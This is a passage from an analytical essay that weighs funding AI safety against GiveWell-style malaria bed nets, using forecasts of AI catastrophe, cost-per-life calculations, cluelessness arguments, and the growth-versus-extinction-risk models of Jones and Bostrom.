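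Bed nets and AI safety still differ when we add up all the gifts. Whether one net saves a child depends largely on local chance, so the results average out across 92 million nets, and GiveWell can be fairly confident that many thousands of children will survive. Donors to AI safety all depend on the same outcome, and in the example there is a 99% chance that all their work makes no difference to whether humanity survives. Wilkinson's point that some long shots will succeed is therefore little reassurance to them.

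Risk aversion can favour either cause. A donor who wants to be confident that her own money did some good should buy bed nets. A donor who cares about the state of the world, and gives extra weight to its worst outcomes, has a stronger reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, just as a cautious homeowner buys insurance that will probably never pay out. But Richard Pettigrew argued in "Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction" (2022) that sufficiently risk-averse altruists might prefer humanity to end if they think a long and miserable future would be worse than extinction.

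Fanaticism is a more serious problem for the largest estimates of the future population, which can depend on tiny chances of settling space. A donor who refuses to act on such chances can still count people alive now and people who would live on Earth over the next few centuries. She then has a much weaker case for AI safety, but still has one.

### How quickly influence fades

Even if later centuries are safe, the effects of what we do now may not last. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites studies by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' political forecasts were little better than chance for events more than about five years away. Nobody has a comparable set of forecasts for events more than a century away.

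Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield 10,000 quality-adjusted life years. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by *p*. To get a deliberately low estimate of *p*, he supposes that humanity could raise that chance by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

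The benefit lasts until something cancels it. Humanity might die out later anyway. Alternatively, if it had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. If such events happen at a yearly rate *h*, the benefit still exists after *t* years with probability e^(−ht). Tarsney assumes that life on Earth continues to produce 6 billion quality-adjusted life years annually. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, the far-future benefit is approximately

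p × 6 billion ÷ h

With his low estimate of *p*, this exceeds 10,000 only if *h* is below about 1.2 in 100 million. Tarsney considers that requirement very demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone be higher than that.

Existential risk work does much better if humanity settles other stars. In Tarsney's model, settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and 300 million people live around each star. Existential risk work then comes out ahead if *h* is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad instead assumes that settlers stay at each star for a thousand years, until their colony is crowded enough for people to want to leave, which lowers the limit to about 0.15% per century.

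Tarsney's estimate of *p* is far lower than most people who fund this work would accept. Benjamin Todd guessed in 2017 that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies a *p* of about 10⁻⁷. The table applies the formula above to several values of *p*, assuming humanity never leaves the Solar System.

| Increase in the chance of survival from $1 million | Existential risk work wins if *h* is below |
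|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0000012% a year |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.006% a year |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.6% a year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 6% a year |

If Todd's guess is right, existential risk work does better at any plausible value of *h*, even though the calculation leaves out everyone who lives in the next thousand years. Uncertainty about what money achieves today matters at least as much as uncertainty about how long its effects last.

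Tarsney also accounts for uncertainty about the assumptions. He keeps his low estimate of *p* and assumes at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement and, if settlement happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that *h* is no higher than one in a million a year. The existential risk work is then at least 47 times as good as the health programmes. If he adds a one-in-a-million chance that settlers use the energy of whole stars to run vast numbers of conscious minds, it is more than 100 billion times as good. One reviewer thought the probability of such a future might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

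In a talk about the model, Tarsney called longtermism "mostly robust" to the problem of prediction but warned that its advantage may come largely from very small probabilities of enormous payoffs. His calculations therefore do not support the far-future argument for someone who rejects fanaticism and accepts his low estimate of *p*.

### Cluelessness

Tarsney assumes that we can at least put probabilities on the effects of our actions. Cluelessness means having no justified estimate of whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad, or of how large they are. James Lenman raised the problem in 2000, and Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) illustrates it with the story of Johann Kühberger, a boy who is said to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

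Nobody could have predicted that, and a rescue might just as easily have saved a future peacemaker. When we have no more reason to expect a good surprise than a bad one, it seems reasonable to ignore both. Hilary Greaves argued in "Cluelessness" (2016) that many decisions are harder than this, because we have real but conflicting reasons to expect good and bad effects, and no good way to weigh them.

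The long-term effects of giving out malaria nets are hard to foresee. Saving children may increase the population, or it may reduce it if parents who expect their children to survive decide to have fewer. A larger population might speed up economic growth and scientific progress, or make a country less stable. Foreign donors who pay for nets may also give a government less reason to build its own health service. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks these effects are very unlikely to cancel out exactly, and that their combined effect will probably be much larger than the immediate benefit.

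One answer is to assign a probability, however rough, to each long-run effect and choose the action with the highest expected value. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* proposes to do this for bed nets, beginning with the chance that a change in fertility now affects fertility much later. Writing down the assumptions makes them easier to criticise, but it doesn't supply evidence where a donor has none.

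Mogensen therefore considers a donor who keeps every set of probabilities her evidence allows, rather than choosing one. She prefers one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every set. Suppose the long-run effects of saving a child could be as good as saving 50 more people or as bad as losing 50, depending on which set is right. Buying bed nets then has a higher expected value than doing nothing under some sets and a lower one under others.

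Mogensen applies this rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience. He argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets, though she need not prefer the wish either. Most people find this hard to believe, and Mogensen presents it as a challenge that defenders of nets must meet, not as advice to stop buying them. A less permissive rule could avoid this conclusion, but he thinks the alternatives also have problems.

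Longtermists sometimes claim that preventing extinction avoids the problem of unforeseeable effects, because its most important effect is both large and easy to identify. If the future will be good on balance, preserving it is good, even though we cannot foresee the details. This gives extinction prevention an advantage over bed nets for a donor who counts all the effects of her actions.

But she also has to know that her money reduces the risk. Safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development, and strict rules in one country may move that development to less careful companies elsewhere. Research that makes AI obedient can help a dictator. Thorstad adds that if respected estimates left out three important factors, they probably left out others, so we should not be confident that we know how valuable it is to work on reducing the risk.

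Cluelessness about long-run effects weakens arguments much less if they don't depend on an action's total consequences. A donor who buys bed nets because a child at risk of malaria has a strong claim to help need not predict how the nets will affect Congo's population in 2200. Someone who funds AI safety to protect people alive now can also set aside the far future. Both still need evidence that their money benefits the people they want to help.

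A donor who cares about total consequences has to apply the same standard to both causes. She cannot reject AI safety because its distant effects are unpredictable and then judge bed nets only by the children they save this decade. If she leaves out effects she cannot foresee, she should leave them out for both causes and compare the lives each can be expected to save in the next few decades.

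## What a given sum can be expected to achieve

To compare the two causes by lives saved, a donor has to turn money for AI safety into a change in the chance of a catastrophe. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

fall in risk = chance of a catastrophe × share of it that safety work could avoid × share of the avoidable part that the extra money removes

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, safety work could avoid half of that risk, and $1 billion removes a thousandth of that half. The $1 billion then reduces the risk by 50 in a million, twice the 25 in a million needed to save as many present lives as GiveWell's programmes would with the same money. Researchers have asked thousands of people about the chance of a catastrophe, but there is very little evidence on how much of the risk safety work could avoid or how much of that $1 billion would remove.

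### How likely a catastrophe is

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, using methods it explains in its *FAQ*. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A donor who cannot tell which researchers are right has a reason to use the mean, because the minority who gave very high answers may be correct.

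Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey. Building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting, and worried researchers may be more likely to reply. The results can depend heavily on who responds. When people at a public event at Harvard on the subject answered a similar question, their mean estimate was 50.5%.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. These views on policy don't show how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is, since someone might want a slower pace because of a 2% risk of extinction or because of the effect on jobs.

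The Forecasting Research Institute puts such questions to AI experts and to "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Its panel answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities for one caused by AI:

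| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts' overall figures are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, compared with an estimate of 25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. The experts' overall figures are about a quarter of the way from the slow-progress row to the rapid-progress row, which is roughly where they would be if the experts gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance.

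The 10% in the table is the chance of a catastrophe, not of extinction. If every such catastrophe killed just 10% of people, a 10% chance would mean 80 million expected deaths, as many as a 1% chance of extinction. The definition of catastrophe excludes a takeover or dictatorship that kills few people, but the question to AI researchers includes these outcomes.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group did much to change the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential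 risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

The institute then asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the source of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, according to a summary on the EA Forum. They searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

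How the question is asked also affects the answer. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked the public how likely extinction was, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples.

### When it might happen

Money for safety research does little good if it arrives after the danger. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to exist. AGI here meant a commercial system that beats a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median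 date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

If a donor accepts these dates, she has time to train researchers and fund work that takes decades. If she expects AGI by 2030, she has to fund people who can start now, and she can pay for fewer attempts with the same money.

### How the forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. But both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

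Later forecasts of AI were often too cautious as well. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had himself predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

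Not all forecasts have underestimated AI progress. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

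People can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its dangers. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. That rule would predict no extinction in any year, and its error could never be scored because no one would survive an extinction.

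In the panel's answers, rapid progress raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%. A donor who concludes from the record that rapid progress is likely should therefore give the higher figures more weight. She should not rely on them entirely, because the rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best people at physical tasks, and success at mathematics is weak evidence that it will.

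### How much of the risk is avoidable

No survey covers the share of AI risk that could be avoided. Jones assumed in his baseline that money could remove at most half of the risk, but he had no data on this.

How much a donation can reduce AI risk depends partly on what kind of action is needed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. If so, a donor who funds laboratory research can reduce only part of the avoidable risk, and the rest depends on governments.

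Other people may remove some of the risk without the donor's help. The median expert on the institute's panel thinks there is a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Some panelists expect such events to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity. The expected benefit of her donation excludes any risk that those rules would have removed anyway.

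### From the laboratory to the world

Safety researchers can measure some of their results. They might find that a new training method cuts one kind of misbehaviour by 90% in tests. To turn this into a change in the chance of a catastrophe, a donor needs at least four more numbers. In this invented example, she supposes that:

- there is a 50% chance that the method still works on much more capable systems;
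- the companies that use it account for 50% of the danger;
- this kind of misbehaviour causes 20% of the total risk;
- there is a 10% chance that nobody else would have found the method in time.

The total risk then falls by 0.45% of its starting level (90% × 50% × 50% × 20% × 10%). Only the 90% comes from the laboratory, and the other four figures are guesses. If each guess is three times too high, the true fall is 81 times smaller.

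Better experiments can help with the first guess, for example by testing whether a method that works on small models also works on larger ones. But they cannot show that a model that recognises a test will behave the same way outside it, or that a careless company will adopt the method. Lifland thinks that, given the state of the science, governments cannot avoid contested judgements about which systems are too dangerous to release. A donor estimating what a safety grant will achieve cannot avoid contested judgements either.

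A recent delay shows how much of the calculation the evidence can support. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later, because the company's other research went on. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

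He expects more from rules about how companies use finished models. If a company waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

Converting a delay into a reduction in extinction risk requires an estimate of how much each day of delay lowers that risk. If an extra year of preparation lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, 2.5 days would lower it by about 70 in a million, nearly three times the reduction that $1 billion has to achieve. If the year lowered it by a tenth of a point, 2.5 days would lower it by about 7 in a million. The model of AI progress estimates the length of the delay, but not how much an extra year would lower the risk. The estimate of 2.5 days also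 leaves out whatever Anthropic gained directly by improving its security, which may be the larger benefit.

### Three cases

The table works through the chain for $1 billion, counting only the 8 billion people alive now and treating every catastrophe as extinction.

| | Optimistic | Middling | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Share that safety work could avoid | 50% | 40% | 25% |
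| Share of the avoidable part that $1 billion removes | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fall in risk | 1,000 in a million | 20 in a million | 0.1 in a million |
| Lives saved, in expectation | 8 million | 160,000 | 800 |
| Cost per life saved | $125 | $6,250 | $1.25 million |

The probabilities for the optimistic, middling and sceptical cases come respectively from the worried group in the follow-up to the 2022 study, the median AI researcher in 2023 and the median superforecaster in 2022. The other inputs are guesses. In the optimistic case, AI safety work achieves 40 times what it needs to match GiveWell's programmes. It falls just short in the middling case and short by a factor of 250 in the sceptical case, where it also misses the US government's much lower threshold of about 0.3 in a million.

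The best and worst results differ by a factor of 10,000. The chance of a catastrophe accounts for a factor of 50 and the share of the risk that is avoidable for a factor of 2. The largest factor, 100, comes from the estimate of how much risk the money removes, which has the least evidence behind it.

That number may be easier to judge by imagining that the whole field's spending doubles. Suppose others will spend $20 billion on AI safety before the danger arrives, and each doubling of the total removes the same share of the avoidable risk. An extra $1 billion is then worth about 7% of a doubling. The optimist's estimate therefore implies that a doubling would remove 14% of the avoidable risk, the middling estimate 1.4%, and the sceptic's 0.14%. Someone who accepts the other middling inputs but thinks a doubling would remove 5% should expect the extra $1 billion to cut the risk by about 70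 in a million, which is enough for it to do more good than the same money spent on nets.

A donor who is unsure which case is right should weight each by its probability rather than use the middling one. If she gives the optimistic case a 5% chance and assumes that the money otherwise achieves nothing, she expects the risk to fall by 50 in a million. She would have to be at least 97.5% sure that the optimistic case is wrong to prefer nets on expected lives saved. Much of the argument for AI safety therefore depends on how much probability she should give a favourable estimate that nobody can check.

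### What a hundredth of a point costs

Funders sometimes ask what they should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. At $5,000 per life and with 8 billion people alive, the answer is up to $4 billion if only present lives count. The published assumptions imply these prices:

| Source of the assumption | Price of a 0.01-point cut | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's guess in 2017 | $1 billion | Extinction risk in general |
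| Shulman and Thornley's best guess | up to $8 billion | A package mostly for pandemics |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $10 billion | AI safety |
| Cotra, in a 2021 interview | $20 billion | Work on pandemics |
| Shulman and Thornley's minimum effect | up to $40 billion | The same package |
| Lewis | $100 billion | Existential risk in general |

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that her figure was about $200 trillion for each world saved. She called it conservative and thought work on AI would probably do better. All six prices depend on someone's judgement of how much risk the money would remove. Only Todd's is below $4 billion. If later generations together count for ten times as much as the present one, a donor could pay up to $44 billion, and only Lewis's price would exceed that.

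In 2023, Rethink Priorities published a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that uses ranges instead of single guesses. Users enter a project's cost, the chance that it has no effect, the chance that any effect is harmful, and how much it could change the risk. The program runs the calculation many times with different values. This shows how uncertain the answer is and keeps people from forgetting that most attempts may achieve nothing, although the ranges are still judgements.

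### When safety work does harm

Safety work can also increase the danger, which is why the AI safety fund scores below zero under Donor Compass's sceptical worldview. A well-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop it. It made models better at following instructions, which helped companies turn them into popular chatbots. Those chatbots brought far more money into the race to build stronger systems. People in the field still disagree about whether the technique did more good than harm.

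Funding a safety test may make things worse if the test is weak and a company releases a dangerous system because it passed. Advocacy can also backfire by turning safety into a cause that one political party opposes.

Suppose $1 billion has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 50 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by 30 in a million. The expected fall is 18 in a million (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 30). The money probably helps, but nets save more lives. A donor can improve the odds by choosing work that does little to make AI more powerful, such as protecting a company's models from theft. Nets also have drawbacks, but researchers can look for them among the people who receive the nets.

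### What the next dollar buys

Even if the average results are good, another $1 billion may not be worth giving. If Karnofsky is right that ten times as much money achieves only about twice as much, then after a field's funding has grown tenfold, an extra dollar does about a fifth as much good as it would have before. An estimate from 2016 or 2021 can therefore be far too high for a donor today, even if it was right at the time.

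Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a lack of grantmaking staff had held back its spending. When the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would be roughly $17 million to $33 million each.

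These accounts do not show that good projects have run out. Hazell points out that grantmakers also create projects, for example by recruiting founders, so more grantmakers might find more to fund. AI systems may also come to do much of the research, so spending on computing power could replace some of the scarce researchers. But a donor who has to spend $1 billion this year cannot count on either. She may fund weaker projects, or work that another funder would have supported anyway.

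Nets get more expensive too. If her money would go to a grant that only just meets GiveWell's minimum, AI safety has to lower the risk by only 12.5 in a million, which it does in the middling case.

### Two kinds of error

Estimates for health programmes tend to be too high because the programmes that look best are often those whose measurement errors were in their favour. Suppose a charity evaluator compares 20 equally good programmes and measures each with a typical error of 30%. The one that looks best will appear, on average, about 56% better than it is. A second trial will usually give a result closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and GiveWell corrects for it when it lowers its estimates below what early trials found.

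People who compare AI safety projects also pick the ones with the most favourable estimates, but no second trial follows to check those estimates. They would learn very little from the outcome itself. Someone who thinks the true chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is equally likely to be 20% or 0.4% should, if the century passes safely, still give the 20% figure a probability of about 45% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.996)). A model of AI risk can therefore be badly wrong in either direction for decades without anyone finding out.

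Karnofsky's remedy for noisy estimates, known as Bayesian shrinkage, moves a donor only part of the way from her starting belief to a new estimate. If she measures everything in factors of ten, the part is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is how widely she thinks projects vary and *e* is the typical error of the estimate. Suppose she expects $1 billion of AI safety work to lower the risk by about 1 in a million, give or take a factor of ten, so *s* is 1. She then sees the optimist's estimate of 1,000 in a million and thinks that such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100, so *e* is 2. She should move a fifth of the way (1 ÷ (1 + 4)). The estimate is three factors of ten above her starting point, so she moves up by 0.6 of a factor of ten, to about 4 in a million. An estimate for nets that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.6 would move her more than 95% of the way from an equally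 uncertain starting point.

The donor's median estimate of the fall in risk is now four in a million, well below her break-even of 25, but expected value depends on the mean. Her mean is about 33 in a million, because she still allows for a small chance that the money works extremely well. Half of that mean comes from a 2% chance that the risk falls by more than about 280 in a million. If she goes by expected lives saved, she should fund AI safety, even though she thinks it will probably do less good than nets.

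The answer changes if she starts by expecting projects to vary by a factor of only about three, so that *s* is 0.5. The same estimate then leaves her with a middle value of 1.5 in a million and an average of about 3, and nets do about eight times as much good. GiveWell can base its starting belief on the results of many earlier health programmes, but nobody has a record of how widely the effects of earlier attempts to prevent an AI catastrophe varied.

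## What advanced AI could do to poverty, and what delaying it would cost

The calculations so far treat malaria nets and AI safety as separate. They assume that a child saved by a net lives another 60 years, and that AI changes neither the number of children saved nor how long they live. Some donors now think this is a mistake and that advanced AI makes development work pointless. They argue that if AI goes well, it will end poverty and disease anyway, and if it goes badly, everyone will die. Others say only that AI will change the world so much that donors should keep their money until they can see what people need.

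### Undercut or outweighed

Greaves and MacAskill claim that AI safety work does more good than bed nets, even if the nets work as well as GiveWell expects. A separate claim is that AI would make the nets nearly worthless, even to a donor who cares only about poor people alive today. Someone can reject the second claim and still accept the first.

Whether AI undercuts a project depends largely on when the benefits arrive. Suppose that in 2027 a donated bed net saves a two-year-old girl, and another donor starts a 20-year programme to build a competent tax authority. If AI overtakes people at nearly all work in 2035, the girl will already have had eight more years of life, while the programme will still have 12 years to run.

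| | Girl saved in 2027 | 20-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| When AI arrives in 2035 | She is ten | It is less than half finished |
| If AI kills everyone that year | She has had eight more years of life | It has achieved very little |
| If AI soon ends poverty | She is alive to benefit | Much of the work may turn out to be unnecessary |
| If AI changes little in her country | She is 22 when the programme ends | It begins to pay off fully in 2047 |

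If the chance of extinction in 2035 is 10%, the girl's expected gain falls from 60 years to about 55. If there is also a 40% chance that AI makes the tax programme unnecessary, the programme loses about half its value. Nets lose much less because they protect children for only a year or two, and a child who dies in 2027 cannot benefit from anything AI invents later.

A 10% chance that AI kills everyone reduces the expected value of helping people now by at most 10%, so only someone nearly certain of catastrophe could call the help pointless. Similarly, few people think the risk of nuclear war is a reason to close health ministries.

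People still die because nobody pays for or delivers bed nets and HIV drugs that already exist. Most deaths of young children in poorer countries would not happen in rich ones, so the knowledge to prevent them is already there. This weakens the hopeful case for AI, which depends on poor people mainly lacking inventions. AI may well design better malaria drugs, and no industry will use AI to obstruct efforts against the disease. An AI far more capable than people might also solve the problems of money and politics, but assuming this is a much bigger step than assuming it will be good at chemistry.

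Waiting to donate also has drawbacks. Money invested at 5% a year grows by about 48% in eight years, but children die in the meantime, and the larger sum saves no more lives if the cost of saving each one also rises by half. Charities that lose their funding also lose experienced staff. If uncertainty about AI were a good reason to stop anti-poverty work, it would also count against much AI safety research, since methods that control today's systems may not work on those of 2035.

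### Whether AI wealth would reach the poorest

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* examines what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. AI is spreading to these countries unusually fast. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach poorer countries and the internet about 20, but middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

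The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI puts 4.5% of jobs in developing economies at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. But if developing economies keep using AI as little as they do now, the World Bank expects it to raise their productivity much less than that of rich countries.

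The poorest countries are also the least prepared to use AI. Rwanda is the only one of the 25 low-income countries with a national AI strategy. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity, more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, and almost 90% of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Tools built elsewhere may also give bad advice. One medical tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from rich countries.

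Some AI programmes work. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped farmers decide how much to plant and spend, and saved some of them as much as $560 each. But the World Bank found little definitive evidence that AI is speeding up growth or improving public services on a large scale. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure whether it improves patients' health or the quality or efficiency of their care. The Bank hopes AI could let countries do in a decade what might have taken a century, but this is only a possibility, and it depends on governments providing power, schools and working institutions. That partly reverses the argument about the 20-year programme, because a competent tax authority may help determine whether a country gains from AI at all.

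None of this shows what would happen if AI could do nearly all work. Most poor people live by their labour and own no shares in AI companies or data centres, so falling wages could make them poorer even as the world grew much richer. They would then depend on other people's willingness to share. Giving 800 million people an extra $1,000 a year would cost $800 billion, which is less than 1% of world output today and would be less than 0.1% if output grew tenfold. Sharing would be easier then, but the world can already afford this and has not done it. Rich countries cut their aid in 2025 while their economies were growing.

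Some funders are trying to bring the benefits of AI to poor people sooner. The Gates Foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects the sum to grow but said that more efficient work cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. A health programme that loses 25% of its budget has to become 33% more productive to deliver the same amount of care. The foundation's $500 million a year is only about 1% of the fall in official aid in 2025.

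The same $1 billion would save about 200,000 lives through GiveWell's programmes, and nobody has a comparable estimate for the AI tools. But researchers can compare clinics that use a diagnostic tool with clinics that don't, so a funder can soon learn whether it works.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

If AI could make everyone richer and healthier, slowing it down would delay those gains. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

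In his simplest model, society runs a powerful AI for *T* years and then switches it off. Consumption grows at rate *g* while the AI runs, so it ends up e^(gT) times as high. Each year also brings a risk δ that everyone dies, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). One more year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6. People should therefore run the AI until v(c) has risen to g/δ. With growth of 10% a year and a yearly risk of 1%, that means running it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

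How long this takes depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption (η = 1), v(c) rises slowly, and the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer and gives humanity a one in three chance of dying out. If η is 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best policy is never to switch the AI on, at either value of η.

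Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate his first model. He uses a second model to calculate the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for permanently faster growth. In that model, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
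| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is 2, even infinite wealth justifies little risk of catastrophe, because the welfare people get from wealth has a limit. On the scale Jones uses, an average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units. The model sets no such limit on the value of a longer life. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people should accept a risk of more than one in four for that gain, since both the gain and the possible loss are in years of life. Medicine therefore matters much more than growth to anyone who thinks extra money soon adds little to welfare.

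Giving future generations more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. That figure assumes the only choice is between using AI now and never using it. A society that could wait for safer AI would get most of the benefit with less risk, and Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best.

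Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds ordinary growth and a temporary pause to the simple model. If the economy still grows by 2% a year when the AI is off, people give up less by switching it off, and in one case the best length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% has effects on the value of the future ranging from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of about 3.3%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk.

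Jones also points out that poor people have more reason to accept the risk from AI, since extra consumption is worth more to them. With logarithmic welfare, someone who lives on $800 a year, a fiftieth of the American average, values a year of life at about 2.1 years of consumption. In return for growth of 10% a year, she should accept a yearly risk of catastrophe of up to 4.8%, compared with 1.7% for the average American. But this assumes her income grows as fast as everyone else's. If AI raises it by only 2% a year, she should accept less than 1%, which is below the American's 1.7%. So a poor person has good reason to want AI quickly only if she expects a share of what it produces.

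### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how long people alive now should wait for AI that far surpasses them. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because without such AI everyone alive today will die of something else. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would keep death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching at once with a probability *x* of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

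(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

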